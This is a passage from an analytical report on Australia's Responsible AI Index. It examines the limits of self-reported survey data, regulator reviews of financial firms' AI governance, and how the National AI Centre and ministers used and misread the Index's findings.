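The comparison with the panel's 7.4 is also loose, because tool users rated their ability to use AI responsibly, while panel respondents rated their capability to design and build a responsible AI system. Still, the panel's ratings look inflated. Its Emerging organisations, which scored 16 out of 100 on average, gave themselves 6.5 out of 10, more than the average tool user did. Leading organisations scored 81 but gave themselves 8.0, only 1.5 points more than Emerging organisations, so the self-ratings are a poor guide to what organisations have done.

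Fifth Quadrant's main finding from the tool is that commitment exceeds control: 53% of organisations engage their leadership, but only 17% have oversight suited to autonomous systems. Both figures are reported practices, so this gap differs from the one between what organisations say and what they do. It is also much smaller in the panel, where the figures are 28% and 23%. Few organisations in either group have controls for autonomous AI (at most 23%) or recourse mechanisms (at most 30%).

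### Evidence that relies less on self-report

The best outside check is ASIC's review of 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms. ASIC asked them about their governance, examined their policies and other documents, and collected information on 624 uses of AI as of December 2023. It later met 12 of the firms to question them further.

Of the 23 firms, 12 had AI policies or guidance that mentioned fairness or a related idea, and only 10 had anything in writing about telling consumers when AI was involved. In the 2024 Index, 69% of organisations said they had robust processes to prevent unfair treatment, which requires much more than mentioning fairness in a policy. Twelve of the 23 firms had included some of the AI Ethics Principles in their policies, though in some cases it was unclear how staff were meant to apply them.

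None of the firms appeared to have specific arrangements for contesting AI decisions. At the Index's rate of 30%, about seven of them would have. Some firms pointed to their ordinary dispute process instead, which may be what many Index respondents had in mind when they agreed that people could challenge their AI. ASIC noted that customers are less likely to use such a process if they don't know AI was involved.

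The review also suggests that the Index's scores for practice may be too high. Most firms told ASIC that most of their models had a "human in the loop", but this could mean anything from a person making each decision to somebody testing the model periodically. One firm required staff to enter every model in a register, and discovered while answering ASIC's request that some were missing. Firms in either position could have reported the practice in a survey in good faith.

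ASIC's sample is small and deliberately unrepresentative, since ASIC picked firms it thought were likely to be using AI. ASIC did not test how individual models affected consumers, and it still depended on firms to supply the right documents. The review is also nearly as old as the 2024 Index, so it can't show whether practice has improved since.

More recent evidence comes from the prudential regulator, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and superannuation funds. It examined a group of large institutions in late 2025 and reported its findings in a letter to industry (APRA 2026). Most of the institutions recognised that existing prudential standards apply to AI risk, but few had put governance into practice, and few continuously monitored their models for problems such as bias or drift (a decline in performance over time). Many of their boards relied too heavily on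 presentations from vendors. APRA gives no counts, so its findings don't measure the size of the gap. But these are some of the country's largest and most closely supervised companies, and smaller businesses with no such regulator are unlikely to be doing better.

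## How did the National AI Centre and its Responsible AI Network use the findings?

The National AI Centre (NAIC) used the Index mostly in publicity, as evidence that businesses needed its guidance. The government had planned to do more with it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources told its minister in a March 2023 brief, which it later released under freedom of information law, that the Index was a chance to "benchmark the success of our policies and initiatives", including the Responsible AI Network. The department said it would use the report as "a measure of success" from then on, but there is no public sign that it did.

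The timing of the 2022 survey suited such a test. Fifth Quadrant finished it in November 2022, and the network launched on 16 March 2023, the day before the date on the department's brief. The survey therefore described organisations just before the network could have influenced them. But Fifth Quadrant changed the formula for the next edition, so the 2022 score could no longer serve as a baseline. The next score was 18 points lower, which isn't evidence that responsible AI declined after the network began.

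### The network's launch and its first guide

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, and the NAIC launched the Responsible AI Network on 16 March 2023. The network offered companies guidance, tools and learning modules on law, standards, principles, governance, leadership and technology. Its first "knowledge partners" included Standards Australia, the Tech Council of Australia and Gradient Institute, which was also the research partner for the 2022 Index.

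The Index played no visible part in the Responsible AI Network's launch. CSIRO's *Australia announces world first responsible AI Network to uplift industry* (2023) doesn't mention it, and instead cites conversations with hundreds of organisations about data quality, privacy and security. Stela Solar, the NAIC's director, gave another reason for the network in *AI ethics alliance to put Australian businesses ahead of global curve*: she expected a wave of international standards to catch companies by surprise. The NAIC published a different survey that week. According to B360 Nepal's *Australia launches responsible AI network*, it covered 200 business decision-makers and AI service providers and found an average of A$361,315 in extra revenue per AI initiative. The 2022 Index was not due until April, which may be why nobody cited it.

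The NAIC began using the Index three months later, in June 2023, when it published Gradient Institute's guide to putting the AI Ethics Principles into practice. The guide explains practices such as impact assessments and pilot studies and identifies who in an organisation needs to be involved. CSIRO (2023) called it the network's first major publication, introduced it with the Index's finding that 82% of businesses believed they were practising AI responsibly while less than 24% had measures in place, and ended by inviting readers to join the network.

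This is the clearest case of the network using the Index, and the Index may have influenced more than publicity. The 2022 report had recommended guidance on how to implement the eight principles, and Gradient Institute then wrote that guidance. But the institute was already working on both projects, so it may have planned the guide anyway.

CSIRO cited the Index again in an account of a 2023 webinar with a NAIC speaker, which also promoted the network. The account attributed the claim that most Australian CEOs can't tell you how their companies use AI to the 2022 report. It is unclear where this claim came from, since only 9% of the survey's respondents were CEOs, and 80% of all respondents agreed that their organisation could show and explain how its algorithms work. Beyond the guide and the webinar, there is little evidence that the network itself used the Index.

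### The 2024 edition and the minister's 29%

The NAIC had moved from CSIRO to the department by the time the next edition came out in September 2024. The department, which had written the AI Ethics Principles, was now paying through the NAIC for the survey of how well organisations followed them.

Husic announced the results on the day the government released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and a proposals paper on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. The Index provided evidence that businesses needed the Standard's guidance. Fifth Quadrant in turn promoted the Standard in its 2024 report, which ends by listing five benefits of adopting it, including competitive advantage and lower legal risk, and recommending the NAIC's guide. The survey can't have measured any benefits of the Standard, because fieldwork finished more than four months before the Standard came out.

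In *Aussie businesses need more guidance on safe AI adoption*, Husic said that 78% of Australian businesses believed their use of AI was safe and responsible, but that they were right in only 29% of cases. The 78% is the average level of agreement with eight statements in the survey, and the 29% is the average take-up of eight related practices. The survey did not check whether any respondent's belief was correct.

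The practices can't replace such a check, because a statement can be true without the practice paired with it. On the minister's reading, a company with no security vulnerability to report would be wrong to say it complied with privacy and security regulations. The 29% may also include organisations that disagreed with the statements, so it isn't the proportion of confident organisations that were right.

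In 2023, CSIRO had already presented agreement with eight separate statements as a single belief about responsible AI. Husic went further by claiming that most businesses are wrong to think their AI is safe, which misreads a finding about missing practices as something much more alarming. He didn't need this claim to argue for more guidance, because the same release reports that the average organisation had adopted only 12 of 38 practices.

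### The 2025 edition and the self-assessment tool

The NAIC announced the next edition on 26 August 2025 under the headline *Australia's national benchmark for responsible AI adoption is now available*. The self-assessment tool, which Fifth Quadrant built and the NAIC sponsored, came out with it. The tool gives organisations a score, a comparison with others of their size and industry, and advice on what to improve next. In its launch post, Fifth Quadrant (2025) called for more organisations to use the tool.

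The government's business website also recommends the tool and the Index, particularly to smaller organisations, on a page titled *Discover your responsible AI maturity*. In October, Fifth Quadrant displayed the Index on a digital poster at the AI Leadership Summit in Brisbane, which the NAIC sponsored, and encouraged people there to try the tool. Fifth Quadrant's *AI Leadership Summit 2025* (2025) also mentions that the firm runs a separate survey for the NAIC on AI adoption by small and medium businesses.

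At the same summit the NAIC's head, Lee Hickin, announced the Guidance for AI Adoption, which replaced the Standard's ten guardrails. Fifth Quadrant had published its first results from the list of practices matched to those guardrails only about two months earlier. Revising the list again would make scores harder to compare with those of 2024 and 2025, but keeping it would leave the Index based on guidance that the government has withdrawn.

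Nearly 250 organisations used the tool, and Fifth Quadrant later called this uptake a strong signal of how seriously businesses take responsible AI. That seems generous, since the tool was free, the government promoted it, and the 2025 panel survey alone had 418 respondents.

### Did responsible AI make organisations more productive?

The press release for the 2025 edition, which the Journal of Cyber Policy reproduced, said that 30% of organisations "report improved efficiency through responsible AI". But the survey question was about the extent to which AI had achieved various outcomes, and it didn't mention responsible AI. The 30% are the respondents who gave AI 9 or 10 out of 10 for improving productivity and the use of resources, and they could include organisations with no responsible AI practices.

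The mistake may have started in the 2025 report itself, which puts the results under the heading "What are the business outcomes of RAI?" (responsible AI), although the text beside the chart correctly credits AI. The breakdown by maturity level gives little support to the press release:

| Maturity level | Average practices in place (of 45) | Average AI technologies used | Rated AI 9–10 for productivity | Said AI standards had increased efficiency and reduced risk |
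|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 4–5 | 1.6 | 25% | 26% |
| Developing | 11–12 | 2.9 | 25% | 49% |
| Implementing | 18–19 | 4.2 | 35% | 57% |
| Leading | 32–33 | 5.5 | 47% | 84% |

(The last column covers only the 393 organisations that had AI standards or guidelines.)

Developing organisations had more than twice as many practices as Emerging ones, but were no more likely to report high productivity gains. More than half of the organisations in the 30% had an Index score below 50 (this report's own calculation, as are the others below). Leading organisations did report more gains, but they also used over three times as many AI technologies as Emerging ones, which gave them more chances to benefit regardless of how responsibly they used AI.

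The last column shows answers to a question that fits the claim better. Fifth Quadrant asked organisations with AI standards or guidelines what value they had gained from them, and 52% chose increased operational efficiency and reduced risk. The press release could have accurately presented this larger figure as what respondents believed. It would still be weak evidence that the standards had these effects, because the question's wording implies that they brought some value and the answer combines efficiency with risk reduction.

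The government's business website tells smaller organisations that, according to the Index, "even small steps" can lead to greater productivity and stronger customer trust. The Index's survey didn't test the effect of small steps, and its sample didn't include businesses with fewer than 20 staff. The organisations that had taken the fewest steps were also the least likely to say that standards had made them more efficient.

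### The centre, the network and the Index in 2026

The NAIC has continued to grow as a source of guidance, but its recent descriptions of itself leave out the network and the Index. *A new front door for AI in Australia* (Hickin, 2026), which introduced a new government AI website in May, mentions neither. On that website, the NAIC says it provides guidance, templates, examples and programs, and supports the centres that help small businesses start using AI. It isn't clear whether the network still operates under its own name.

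In July 2026 the government set up an Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, the office will coordinate the design of a new Australian AI standard and the legislation for it, including energy and water requirements for large data centres and protections for copyright. These differ greatly from the business practices that the Index counts. The new office works with the industry department but has not absorbed the NAIC. In September, the National AI Centre's *About us* still listed the NAIC as part of the industry department.

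Fifth Quadrant had not published a 2026 edition by then either. Its download page still listed the 2025 report as the latest, although the previous two editions had come out in August and September.

### Can the Index measure whether outreach works?

The 2024 report, which the department paid for, found that 67% of survey respondents had heard of Australia's AI Ethics Principles. Fifth Quadrant concluded that the department's efforts to promote the principles "are having a significant impact", but the survey contains no evidence of what made respondents aware of them.

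Awareness had already risen between 2021 and 2022, before the network existed. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents said they had heard of the international standard for AI management systems, which had come out only in late 2023. That is about the same as the 67% who had heard of the government's principles, published more than four years earlier, so the 67% may mostly reflect how closely these respondents follow AI, or how readily they answer yes. The comparison is imperfect because standards were one of the network's six subjects and it may have publicised this one. The 2025 report has no awareness figure, so it doesn't show whether awareness changed after 2024.

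The Voluntary AI Safety Standard came out between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, which allows something closer to a before-and-after test. In the 2025 survey, 33% of organisations said they had the Standard in place, yet the average organisation had 32% of the listed practices in place in both years. Perhaps seven months was too short for the Standard to change much, or some respondents said they had adopted it when they had only read it. Organisations might also have done less without it. The survey can't distinguish these explanations because it has no comparison group of similar organisations that the Standard didn't reach.

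The national average is also too imprecise to measure the effect of a programme that reaches only some businesses. If the network had reached 5% of the organisations in the survey's target group and raised their scores by an excellent 10 points each, the national average would have risen by only half a point. The margin of error on a change between two editions is about 2.7 points, so the network would have to reach more than a quarter of those organisations, with the same effect on each, before the change could be distinguished from chance. The average would not show any effect on the smallest businesses, which the NAIC also tries to help.

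To evaluate its outreach, the NAIC would need to know which organisations it had reached. The published reports give no results for contact with the network or use of the NAIC's guidance, but Fifth Quadrant could easily add a survey question on each. A higher score among users still wouldn't prove that the guidance worked, because organisations that already take responsible AI seriously are more likely to look for it. Fifth Quadrant would have to survey the same organisations before and after they used the guidance. Better still, the NAIC could offer intensive help to a randomly chosen half of the businesses that apply for it, then compare their practices with those of the other half a year later.
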